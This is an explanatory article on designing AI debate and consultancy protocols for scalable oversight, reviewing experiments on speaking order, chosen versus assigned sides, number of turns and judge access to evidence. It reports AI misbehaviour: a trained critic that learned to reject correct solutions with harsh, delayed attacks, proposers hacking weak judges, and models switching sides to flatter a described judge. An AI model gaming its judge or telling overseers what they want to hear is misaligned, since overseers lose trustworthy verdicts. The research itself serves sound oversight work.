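Swapping the order of the speeches works only if they still make sense afterwards. In a simultaneous debate they do, because each side writes its speech for a round without seeing the other's speech for that round. The designer can exchange the two speeches in every round, correct the labels, and give the judge a readable transcript.

In a sequential debate, the second speech answers the first. Suppose one debater objects that a passport will arrive late, and the other replies that expedited service takes two weeks. If the reply is moved to the front, the judge sees an answer to an objection that nobody has raised yet. To swap the speaking order, the designer has to run a new debate in which the other side goes first.

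Changing the speaking order in a debate will change the speeches, because a model that moves to a new position will have read different answers before writing its own. In *When Order Matters* (2026), three AI models cooperate on a question with no outside judge. In the first round, the first model answers alone, the second answers after reading one answer, and the third answers after reading two.

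If the verdict changes when a sequential debate is rerun with the speaking order swapped, the judge may favor a position, the speeches may have differed in quality, or having the last word may have helped. Running many questions in both orders lets a designer measure the total advantage of a speaking position. This is enough to compare debaters fairly, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage would disappear with a less biased judge. Testing the same judge on simultaneous debates would give a rough estimate of that part.

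*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reported that the judge favoured the second debater in sequential debates. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used simultaneous debate to avoid this problem, although this means debaters can't reply to each other's arguments until the next round.

With human judges, the advantage may go to the first speaker instead. In Liu and colleagues' sequential detective debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They chose the first speaker about six times in ten, whether or not that speaker was right. In the log-odds formula, these figures give about 0.08 for truth and about 0.45 for speaking first.

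The estimate is shaky because there were only four stories, and the speaking order was fixed within each. The accuser of the real culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. If the two stories in which that accuser spoke first were easier, the same gap would appear without any order effect. Running every story in both orders would have separated the two explanations. Still, the second speaker also spoke last in all of these debates, with no visible benefit.

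### Limiting the last word

One reason may be that Liu and colleagues restricted the last speech. They told debaters to use rebuttals to reinterpret evidence already presented to the judge, and not to introduce anything new. Under that rule, a liar who speaks last can still twist a fact, but cannot introduce a new one that the opponent has no chance to challenge. Someone must enforce the rule, because a judge who cannot spot a false claim may also fail to notice that a claim is new.

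Choosing the speaking order at random gives honest and dishonest debaters the last word equally often, but it remains just as useful to a liar, who in half of the debates can make a claim that the opponent has no chance to answer. Simultaneous closing statements are fairer because both sides get an unanswered speech, and neither can tailor it to the other's. But both can still make false claims that nobody will correct.

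In a proposer-critic protocol, the designer cannot randomise the speaking order, because the critic has nothing to criticise until the proposer has answered. The designer can choose whether the proposer gets a rebuttal and whether the critic may answer it. These choices fix which role speaks last in every debate, so a model can learn to exploit that position over a long training run.

### A critic that always spoke last

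This happened in a 2026 experiment on competition mathematics. Researchers trained one model, Qwen3-30B, to play both the proposer and the critic on difficult problems. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, was the judge, and its decisions set the rewards. The critic spoke last in both versions of the protocol. In the shorter one, the proposer gave a solution, the critic responded and the judge ruled. In the longer one, the proposer also wrote a rebuttal and the critic answered it before the judge ruled.

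For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer directly on the answer key, which they expected to work best, and another on the judge's opinion with no critic, which they expected to work worst. Proposer accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, the two debate versions ended with accuracy between that of the two comparison runs, as they had hoped.

The verdicts got worse over the same period. In the longer version, after about 50 training steps, the weak judge was right far less often, mainly because it had started rejecting correct solutions.

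The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution as inadequate, repeatedly and in emotional language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In the longer version, the critic also learned to approve the solution in its first response, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then condemn it in its final speech.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge, so that the judge was the same model that the debaters had started from. This judge was almost perfectly accurate at the beginning. It too came to reject more correct solutions in the longer version, though more slowly and less severely. (Google DeepMind's critic, too, rarely conceded by the end of training.)

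Proposers kept improving even while the judge was turning down good work. According to the researchers, this is because a proposer that is likely to be rejected still does best by giving the best solution it can. The training method helped because it compared each solution's reward with the average for eight attempts at the same problem, so a correct solution only had to do better than the incorrect ones.

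Suppose the judge at first accepts 69% of correct solutions and 31% of incorrect ones. If the critic's attacks lower the log-odds of acceptance by 3 for every solution, the judge will accept 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. The judge is still more likely to accept a correct solution, so the proposer still has a reason to get the answer right, but the gap in acceptance rates has shrunk from 38 percentage points to 8. Harsher attacks would shrink it further, until almost no attempt earned a reward and the proposer had little to learn from.

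Whether the critic's behaviour matters therefore depends on what the designer plans to use. The researchers note that someone who will use only the trained proposer's answers might accept a protocol whose verdicts become unreliable. Anyone who wants to rely on the verdicts, or to use the trained critic to find real mistakes, could not accept such a protocol.

The researchers attribute the critic's harsh and delayed attacks to two features of the rules. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, with no separate incentive to be honest, and it spoke last. Both versions of the protocol had both features, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A critic rewarded only for rejections could benefit from harsh attacks wherever it came in the speaking order. The delayed attack more clearly results from speaking last, since it would lose most of its value if the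 proposer could reply.

The comparison with the run that had no critic is less reliable. The results come from one random seed per set-up, so they don't show how much was due to chance. The researchers also put more effort into the prompts for debate than into those for the version without a critic. They report similar results in other runs.

They propose two remedies, neither of which they had tested. One is to penalise the critic heavily if the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. This would give the critic a reason to hold back, but if the same weak judge decides whether the proposer has shown it, the proposer may learn to call every objection spurious.

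The other is to have both sides write their final statements simultaneously. The critic could then no longer shape its closing speech around the proposer's, but it could still save its attack for the end, when the proposer could not answer it. Adding a ban on new objections would prevent this, if the judge could enforce the ban. The researchers say it is unclear whether changes like these will produce a robust protocol or whether each one will only expose a subtler way to win.

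## Whether debaters are assigned a side or choose one

A designer can fill the two sides of a debate in three main ways. In an assigned debate, the designer gives each debater an answer at random, so one has to argue for Bali and the other for Alaska, regardless of which they would recommend. In an open debate, one debater picks an answer and the other has to oppose it. The designer can also leave both sides free, as in a proposer-critic protocol whose critic may agree with the proposer. Consultancy has only one speaker, who either receives a side or, in open consultancy, chooses one.

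When exactly one of two answers is right, assigning sides guarantees that one debater will argue for it and forces another to argue for the wrong one. In training, the debater assigned the wrong answer earns a reward whenever that answer wins, so the model gets practice at defending falsehoods and learns little from the verdicts about which answer to give when a user asks.

When a debater chooses its own side, its reward depends on which answer it picks, so it will learn to pick whichever answer wins more often, true or false. If that answer is false, an opponent required to argue against it limits the damage. The drawback is that the opponent must also argue against the answer when it is correct.

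A critic that can choose to agree with an answer never has to argue against its own view, but it may leave a wrong answer unopposed. Suppose the critic wins whenever the verdict matches its position, and the judge would accept a wrong answer 70% of the time if the critic agreed with it and 40% if the critic objected. The critic then wins 70% of the time by agreeing and 60% by objecting, so it does better by agreeing with the wrong answer, which a critic assigned to object would have opposed.

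### A consultant who would be right 90% of the time

Consultants are usually assigned to argue for the right answer in half of cases and the wrong answer in the other half. This makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right only half of the time. Most published comparisons assign sides this way, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which had consultants argue that claims about COVID-19 and climate were true or false.

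Now suppose the consultant would choose the right answer 90% of the time. If the judge accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability b, the judge's accuracy is 0.5a + 0.5(1 − b) when the designer assigns the sides, and 0.9a + 0.1(1 − b) when the consultant chooses. For three imaginary judges, that gives:

| Judge accepts | Assigned consultancy | Open consultancy |
|---|---|---|
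| Every answer | 50% | 90% |
| 80% of right answers, 50% of wrong ones | 65% | 77% |
| 96% of right answers, 40% of wrong ones | 78% | 92% |

If the second judge reaches 75% accuracy in debates, debate beats assigned consultancy by 10 percentage points but loses to open consultancy by 2, even though the judge and the quality of the arguments are the same.

The second judge would also be more accurate if it accepted every answer from the open consultant. Out of 100 answers, it correctly rejects 5 wrong ones but also rejects 18 right ones, which lowers accuracy from 90% to 77%. To improve on accepting everything, a judge must reject wrong answers at more than nine times the rate at which it rejects right ones. A judge that catches half of the wrong answers must therefore reject fewer than one in 18 right answers.

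People struggled with a similar task in an experiment by Recchia and colleagues. Each of 192 participants answered four hard two-option questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Before answering, they questioned an AI model they knew was usually right. The model answered three of the four questions correctly (75%), while the participants scored 71%. Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall score of 73% was not reliably better than the other group's 69%.

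Assigning sides is still useful in experiments. One of the researchers behind the earlier consultancy experiments explained that the even split was never meant as a way to get answers from a model. When a judge who simply trusts the model is already right 90% of the time, two methods of supervision will look much alike because neither can add much. An even split lowers that baseline to 50%, which makes the judge's gain easier to see.

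### Roger's case for open consultancy

In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that debate researchers should have to show that debate outperforms open consultancy, a training method in which the model chooses which side to argue. The model writes a justification for its side, a weaker judge estimates how likely that side is to be right, and the estimate becomes the model's reward. After training, the user accepts whichever side the model picks, without consulting the judge. Roger wanted a method that would work even on a model that knows more than its supervisors and would prefer to mislead them.

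The argument depends on how convincing the best case for each answer is. Suppose the judge gives the best case for the right answer a 70% chance of being right, and the best case for the wrong answer 60%. The model gets a higher reward for choosing the right answer, so training pushes it to do so every time, even if it would otherwise choose the wrong one. In an assigned consultancy, the same judge would accept whichever case it heard, because both seem more likely right than wrong, and would be correct half of the time. The judge could do better only by knowing to set its threshold for accepting an answer between 60% and 70%.

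Open consultancy loses its advantage if the cases for the right and wrong answers are equally convincing. A deceptive model can then choose the wrong answer and be just as convincing, while random assignment would at least give the judge even odds of being right.

Roger also described situations where open consultancy would beat debate. In one, luck has a large effect on how convincing each argument is. If true arguments are more convincing on average, but only by a fifth of the standard deviation due to luck, a judge comparing one true argument with one false one would pick the true one about 56% of the time. A consultant who cannot predict the luck still does best by choosing the true answer every time. The calculation assumes that putting two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is, which Roger acknowledged was unrealistic.

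Choosing a side also has an advantage on questions that take long calculations. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to start an honest calculation, because the result will favour the opponent half of the time. A consultant who chooses can calculate first and then pick a side.

The researcher who defended the even split replied that these benefits come from letting the model choose and have little to do with consultancy. A model in debate training could also pick the answer it expects to win, argue for it against the next most promising one, and learn from the verdict. Roger agreed that debate used this way would have the same benefits.

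Akbir Khan, who led the 2024 QuALITY experiments with AI debaters, made the more basic objection that how convincing an argument is depends on the protocol. A skilled model could write plausible proofs that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one of them might accept either. In a debate, the judge sees both and has to choose. Khan therefore saw no reason to assume that the truth has an advantage in consultancy, and without that advantage a deceptive model that chooses its own side can mislead the judge every time. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter.

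Even if the truth has an advantage, the judge can undo it by learning that the consultant is nearly always right. The judge may then give every answer full marks, and the reward will no longer distinguish right answers from wrong ones. To prevent this, Roger proposes that the judge score each argument as if the consultant had been assigned its side at random, even though the consultant chose it.

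### When the chooser is wrong

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues compared the assigned and open versions of both protocols, using 128 two-option questions from each of nine tasks. In three tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Five others had no hidden text and covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all far weaker than current models.

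When debaters were assigned sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. When a text was hidden from the judge, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when answering unaided. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no improvement over answering unaided.

For the open versions, they reused the same transcripts. They asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, treated its answer as its choice of side, and kept the consultancies where the assigned side matched. In the debates, they treated the debater arguing for that answer as the one who had chosen a side. Gemini's choice was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

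In open consultancy, judges were about equally convinced by consultants who had chosen the right answer and those who had chosen the wrong one. In open debate, they followed the chooser less often, which made them slightly less accurate when the chooser was right and much more accurate when the chooser was wrong. Because the chooser was usually right, the losses could outweigh the gains, and on the tasks with a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy.

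A made-up example shows why a designer might still prefer debate. Suppose the chooser is right on 84 questions out of 100. The consultancy judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, while the debate judge accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The consultancy judge is more accurate, by 77% to 75%, but accepts about 14 of the 16 wrong answers, compared with 8 for the debate judge. In training, the consultant would win just as often with wrong answers as with right ones, so it would not be rewarded for being right. The debater would win 30 percentage points more often with right answers.

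The study does not refute Roger's argument, though, because it compared how judges reacted to right and wrong choices on different questions. Kenton and colleagues suspected that the questions the consultant got wrong were harder than average, which would also make its errors harder for the judge to spot. Roger's argument is about whether the consultant would have convinced the judge more easily by arguing for the other answer to the same question. It also concerns a model trained to be convincing, and these consultants had no such training. Commenting on the results, Roger was not surprised that open consultancy failed when the consultant was mistaken, because its purpose is to extract what a model believes and it cannot correct a false belief.

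Reusing transcripts also meant that the debaters never chose a side, so the experiment could not show whether they would choose differently if they were trying to win. The filtering was easy to get wrong. After a reader questioned the original results, Kenton and colleagues found an error in how they had selected the consultant's side, and their corrected charts from July 2024 showed higher accuracy for open consultancy.

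### Choosing a side to suit the judge

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) let models choose a side after learning who would supposedly judge them. They started with 300 questions that had no agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military is likely to use for mass destruction. Others were opinion questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity.

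The researchers first had to establish what each model believed. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) every question five times, took each model's most common answer as its belief, and checked it with a reworded version of the question. They dropped any question on which a model was inconsistent, which left 145. They acknowledge that consistency is a rough test of belief, but it at least gave them a measure that didn't depend on the debate.

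Each model then chose a side to defend before a judge whose described views clashed with its own. For a dilemma where the model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when the prompt did not describe the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they would have no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

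The prompt told the models to convince the judge and win, so this is evidence of tactics rather than spontaneous sycophancy. Training would reward the same goal, and a debater could then learn the judge's views from the verdicts even if no prompt described them.

The models chose sides and wrote their arguments for the judge described to them, but the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not play that person and was instructed to be objective. It is therefore unknown whether switching sides would have helped them.

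Carro and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. Using the Elo system from chess, they rated each model separately for debates where it argued for its belief and debates where it argued against it. All four models rated higher when arguing for it. Consultants also won more often on the side they believed, whether they chose that side or were assigned it.

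This could mean that models are worse at defending what they do not believe, which would support debate's premise that lying is harder than telling the truth. It would also give reason to distrust experiments that assign sides. A debater assigned a false answer can usually tell that it is false, and may argue poorly because its developers trained it to be honest. A model that believed the false answer might be a much more dangerous opponent.

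But the judge may simply have agreed with the models. In simultaneous debates, Haiku ruled on each question 24 times, with different debaters on each side, and on average gave the same answer 84.5% of the time, so the question seems to have mattered far more than who was arguing. Some of the dilemmas were also one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they do not have. If Haiku shared the debaters' view on such questions, the side they believed in would tend to win regardless of how well they argued.

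The quality ratings showed the opposite pattern. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5-chat compare pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side that model believed and one against. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people. A simpler possibility is that the less popular side of a dilemma needs more explaining. In either case, rewarding debaters for the quality of their arguments instead of the verdict might favour arguments for the side they don't believe.

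The study used both sequential and simultaneous debates, in which each side gave three speeches of about 200 words. Overall Elo ratings were similar in the two formats, although GPT-4o did better in simultaneous debates and Gemini in sequential ones. A 100-point Elo lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Debater | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 107.6 | 110.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 | 12.9 |
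| GPT-4o | −59.8 | −35.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −53.8 | −88.3 |

The second speaker had a significant advantage in five of the six pairings in the sequential debates. This may be because it spoke last, or because of how the sides were chosen. The first speaker chose its side, often to suit the described judge, and the second speaker got the other one. The second speaker's side was often the one the models believed in and the real judge seems to have preferred. The researchers repeated each debate with the other model choosing and speaking first, but that model had the same reason to suit the described judge, so the repeat does not separate the two explanations.

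None of these results can show whether judges reach the truth more often when debaters are assigned a side or when they choose one. Carro and colleagues used subjective questions, which have no answer key, so they could measure which side won but not whether it was correct.

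## How many turns and how many words each side gets

A designer controls the length of a debate by setting how many turns each side gets, how many words fit in a turn, and who can end the debate. With 600 words a side, for example, the designer could allow one long speech or six speeches of 100 words, and the judge would have the same amount to read. One long speech leaves room for a complete argument, while several short ones give the opponent more chances to answer.

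Suppose two AIs debate whether to holiday in Alaska or Bali, and the debater for Bali says that expedited passports take two weeks, when the passport office has ended that service. If each side gets one speech and they write simultaneously, the debater for Alaska can't correct the claim. With another turn, that debater can say that the service has closed. With one more, the debater for Bali has to produce evidence or drop the claim, and the judge only has to decide whether the service still exists rather than which holiday is better.

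But a debater can also use an extra turn to repeat itself or make a new false claim. The judge may get tired, lose track of who answered what, or mistake length for quality.

### Experiments with human debaters

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave each side one turn. They hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They saw the story alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments.

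The researchers used two methods to identify the most tempting wrong answer. On the questions where both methods gave the same answer, about half of the total, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. The quotations helped, but there was no sign that the arguments added anything.

The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not refute them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether refutation would help by adding a counter-argument to each argument. The 16 judges had all done well in a pilot, and they had up to five minutes for each judgment. They answered once after the opening arguments and again after the counter-arguments. They could also abstain, and the researchers changed the scoring partway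 through to encourage this. The table gives the share of correct answers, counting abstentions as not correct.

| Reward for abstaining | Judges saw arguments? | First judgment | Second judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | No | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| Weak | Yes | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| Strong | No | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Strong | Yes | 60.6% | 64.7% |

With the strong reward for abstaining, judges who read the counter-arguments improved by 4.1 percentage points, but judges who saw no arguments improved by 3.4. With abstentions excluded, neither the arguments nor the extra turn had a significant effect on accuracy.

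A year later, Michael and colleagues found a more encouraging result, with judges 10 percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies. Their debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and the judge decided after each round whether to continue.

The extra turns may not explain the result, because these debates averaged only 2.7 rounds and the studies differed in other ways. Michael and colleagues' judges could not see the story, could question the debaters, and were mostly experienced competitive debaters themselves. Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the story, so they needed the debaters less. Parrish and colleagues also compared debate with having no arguments at all, while Michael and colleagues compared it with a consultant who was wrong half of the time. An experiment that gave the same judges the same questions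 and changed only the number of turns would have isolated the effect of the extra turns.

### Who decides when to stop

Michael and colleagues deducted points from the judge's score for each extra round. The score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. For a judge whose confidence matches their accuracy, going from 90% to 92% confident raises the expected score by slightly more than the 0.05 deducted for a round. An undecided judge has to move further, from 50% to about 63%, to make up for the same deduction.

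Without some limit, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the experiment would no longer test whether a judge can supervise people who know more. The penalty applied only to the judge. If it had also applied to the debaters, a debater who expected to lose would have had a reason to lose quickly.

| Setting | Average rounds | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
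| Human debate | 2.7 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 4.0 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate (GPT-4) | 3.8 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy (GPT-4) | 4.2 | 80% | −1.16 |

Human debates were the only setting in which judges scored better on average than they would have by saying 50% and stopping immediately. In the other settings, judges were usually right, but they lost points for using more rounds, and confident mistakes lower this kind of score sharply. The extra rounds did not make up for those sessions being less informative.

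Judges sometimes stopped too soon. Michael and colleagues found that in a third of the human debates with a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. That is only about eight debates. Because they classified only the wrong verdicts, it is unclear how often judges who stopped early were right.

The stopping rule also affects whether a debater gains by lying. Suppose a false claim raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 70% if the opponent doesn't answer it, but lowers it to 20% if the opponent does. If there is a probability q of another round, and the opponent would use it to answer, the liar wins with probability 0.7 − 0.5q. Lying therefore reduces the debater's chance of winning when q is above 40%. If everyone knows that a speech is the last one, q is zero and lying in it raises the speaker's chance to 70%.

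Michael and colleagues therefore wanted debaters always to argue as if another round might follow. But judges who end the debate when they feel convinced will tend to stop right after a lie has worked, which is when a rebuttal is most needed. The average chance of another round could be well above 40% and still be close to zero after the most persuasive lies. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait for at least one more round after the opening speeches, and again whenever they change their minds, which would help in these cases.

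Another option is to let the debaters decide when to stop. Michael and colleagues tried this in pilot debates, which continued until both sides agreed to end. Debaters were unsure whether they had dealt with a point and kept returning to it. Judges could not ask questions in these pilots and were left with basic confusions. Honest debaters often stopped too early because they overestimated how convincing they had been.

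AI debaters may be overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) describes a four-round test in which five models repeatedly estimated their chances of winning during 28 debates. Their average estimate rose from 49.7% at the start to 58.6% in the closing statements. Only one side can win, so the average across both sides should have stayed near 50%. A rule that ends the debate when one side concedes would probably end few debates.

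### Changing only the number of turns

With AI debaters, researchers can easily vary the number of turns and keep everything else the same. In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues cut debates from three turns to one and found no significant effect on judge accuracy, which they noted agreed with Khan and colleagues' finding on QuALITY. They thought training might change the result if debaters learned to use later turns to attack what their opponents had said.

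Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters in two-turn debates, but judges were just as accurate when each side had only one turn. Judges were almost as accurate (75%, compared with 77% for debate) when they read speeches for both answers from two consultants who could not see each other's arguments. Either the debaters weren't refuting each other effectively or the judges weren't using the refutations. The debaters had only about eight billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

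Extra rounds helped in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), where models debate before a judge decides whether an AI system's response is safe. The study measures the judge's accuracy with kappa, which is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.57 with no debate, 0.70 with one round, 0.73 with three and 0.72 with five. The slight fall after three rounds may be chance. The first round provided most of the improvement, and five rounds cost about 1.6 times as much as one.

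Results are less encouraging when models discuss a problem together to improve their own answers. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy mostly levelled off or fluctuated as rounds were added, and on one set of mathematics problems it gradually fell after the first few rounds.

Many turns and many words can also cause different problems for a judge. *Debatrix* (2024) tested AI judges on 100 online debates. GPT-4 handled long debates well but did worse on debates with many separate speeches. A system that analysed the speeches one at a time, in order, handled both kinds. If other judges have the same difficulty, a designer could try having them take notes after each speech before resorting to fewer turns.

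Word limits address a different weakness, judges' preference for longer arguments. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, debaters' ratings rose significantly with the length of their arguments, and it was hard to tell how much of this was due to better content. They recommend a strict limit, with the debater generating a new speech if the first is too long. Human judges show a milder form of the bias. In Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment, ten extra words made judges about 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer, although arguments for right answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

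A very tight length limit could favour the liar, because refuting a one-sentence false claim may take several sentences. Michael and colleagues settled on 750 characters after finding that lower limits sometimes made it hard to write a coherent argument and that debaters did not always use the extra space under higher ones. They expected other kinds of questions to need different limits.

### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

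The experiments above mostly measure how well judges do. Arcadia Alignment's 2026 study of best-of-N selection tests whether a proposer that is trying to win gives better answers when there are extra turns. It compares three protocols, in which the judge sees only a proposed solution, the solution and a critique, or the solution, a critique and the proposer's rebuttal.

For each question, the debater model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This produces a tree of 50,000 complete exchanges. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged whether the solution was correct by answering "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning. The score of an exchange is the probability the judge gave to "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

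The researchers then worked backwards through the tree. They valued each critique by the scores of its rebuttals, giving more weight to the highest, because the proposer's role is to find the rebuttal that works best. They valued each solution by its critiques, giving more weight to the lowest, because the critic's role is to make the solution fail. They then selected a solution, favouring those with the highest values, and checked how often it was correct. They could make either player more selective by changing the weights, without generating new text.

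Suppose a judge working alone scores a correct solution 0.6 and a wrong one 0.8. A proposer selecting for the judge's approval picks the wrong one. Now suppose the judge also sees a critique and, depending on which critique it sees, scores the correct solution 0.5 or 0.7 and the wrong one 0.1 or 0.7. If the critique is chosen at random, the correct solution averages 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4, so the proposer does better with the correct one.

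The study used 28 questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually, but not always, got wrong. They were programming problems, ARC puzzles (which involve inferring a rule that transforms coloured grids) and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs.

Without a critic, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the proposer's programs less accurate, though the judge approved of them more, a problem called judge hacking. On ARC puzzles, the same selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic reduced judge hacking on both programming and Lean, where the proposer won less often but was right more often. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and ARC. On Lean, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, though the proposer won more often.

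Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference to proposer accuracy. The two-solution example suggests one reason. The most damaging critiques would leave the correct solution at 0.5 and the wrong one at 0.1, but a random critique had already ranked the correct one higher. Arcadia Alignment also notes that its estimates get noisier as the critic gets more selective, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

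The average also hides differences between questions. A more selective critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, usually by finding an input on which the program failed. On at least one question where no critique found such an input, the more selective critic made things worse.

One of the published examples also shows how easily this judge accepted a counterexample. A wrong program used a guessed formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching network. Two critiques tested the formula on a centre point with two end points, where it gives 6. One critique also calculated an average of 6 but described the match as accidental, and the program's score stayed at 0.59. The other calculated 4 and described the formula as wrong, and the score fell to zero.

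Arcadia Alignment counts the second critique as a successful counterexample, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk reaches one end on its first step and then needs four more steps on average to reach the other. The critique was right that the formula fails here, but the judge missed its arithmetic error. A similar error could lead a judge to reject a correct program.

The main weakness of the study is its small number of questions. Fifty thousand exchanges give a lot of information about one question, but there were only ten programming questions, so a single one going from always wrong to always right would move the average by 10 percentage points. The general pattern also held on 30 randomly selected questions, and with other debaters and judges. Another weakness is that the debaters wrote without hidden reasoning, to save money. As a result, critics would raise several supposed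 flaws and withdraw them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

### When a rebuttal is worth its cost

A rebuttal should rescue correct answers from bad criticism without also rescuing too many wrong ones. Suppose that after the critique the judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If a rebuttal wins back half of the rejected answers of each kind, the judge accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates falls from 40 percentage points to 20, so the proposer has less incentive to give a correct answer.

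If a rebuttal wins back half of the rejected correct answers, it can win back no more than a quarter of the rejected wrong ones without shrinking the 40-point gap. It has to be at least twice as persuasive for correct answers because a good critique leads the judge to reject many more wrong answers than correct ones.

This may be what went wrong on Lean. A judge can check the proposer's defence by tracing a program on a particular input or comparing the cells of two grids. It is harder to confirm from memory that a lemma exists in Lean's library under the name the proposer gives. Rebuttals might help on Lean if the judge could look the lemma up.

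Even a rebuttal that improves accuracy may be less useful than spending the same computing another way. Arcadia Alignment tested this by letting the proposer think for as many tokens as the longest exchange contained, with no critic or rebuttal. The debate protocols produced more accurate answers on programming and ARC, but the extra thinking worked better on Lean.

The money could also pay for several critiques of the same answer. A follow-up comment on the study compared averaging the judge's scores over many critiques with selecting the most damaging critique. Averaging had a large effect, while selecting for damage added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal. A designer might therefore get more from several independent critiques than from a longer argument about a single critique.

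The judge's ability also matters. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, adding a rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. Before using rebuttals throughout a training run, a designer can test them on questions with known answers and count how many correct and incorrect answers the judge first rejects but accepts after a rebuttal.

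## What the judge may see, check and ask

A judge who cannot open a debater's source has to take the citation on trust. Designers can address this by giving the judge one or more of four kinds of access to the evidence. Suppose two AIs are arguing about Alaska and Bali, and a traveller is judging them. Both AIs have read the passport office's handbook, but the traveller has not.

- Full source: the traveller can read the handbook too.
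- Checked quotations: the debaters quote the handbook, and software confirms that the words appear in it. The debaters choose what the traveller sees.
- Factual queries: the traveller can put a few questions to a third party who has the handbook and no stake in the debate. The traveller chooses what to check.
- Questions to the debaters: the traveller can ask the debater for Bali whether the expedited service still runs, but the answer comes from someone who wants to win.

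### The hidden stories and the quote checker

Khan and colleagues built their 2024 experiments around checked quotations. The QuALITY stories, which the judge could not see, had a median length of about 7,000 tokens. The researchers used only questions that every unhurried reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had got wrong. In the main experiments, two copies of GPT-4-Turbo read the story and argued for opposing answers over three rounds, writing their speeches simultaneously in each round.

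The quote checker worked in four steps:

1. The debater put a passage between markers that identified it as a quotation.
2. Software removed the punctuation and capital letters from both the passage and the story.
3. It searched the story for an exact match.
4. It labelled the passage verified if it found a match and unverified if it did not, and left the passage in the speech either way.

Human judges saw verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow. Khan and colleagues instructed judges to trust only verified quotations, but the AI judges ignored this at first. When the researchers relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified, the judge's accuracy hardly changed. After they wrote a stricter prompt that explained the labels, relabelling the honest side's quotations lowered the judge's accuracy, and relabelling the dishonest side's raised it. A designer who adds a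 checker therefore needs to test whether the judge uses its results.

Length could also have made the comparison unfair, because a debate has two speakers and a consultancy has one. Khan and colleagues allowed debaters up to 150 words per speech and consultants up to 300, so the judge could read at most 900 words of argument under either protocol.

Both kinds of judge did better with debate than with consultancy. With debate, the AI judge scored 76% and the human judges scored 88%. The AI judge scored 92.5% when it could read the whole story, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with all of it.

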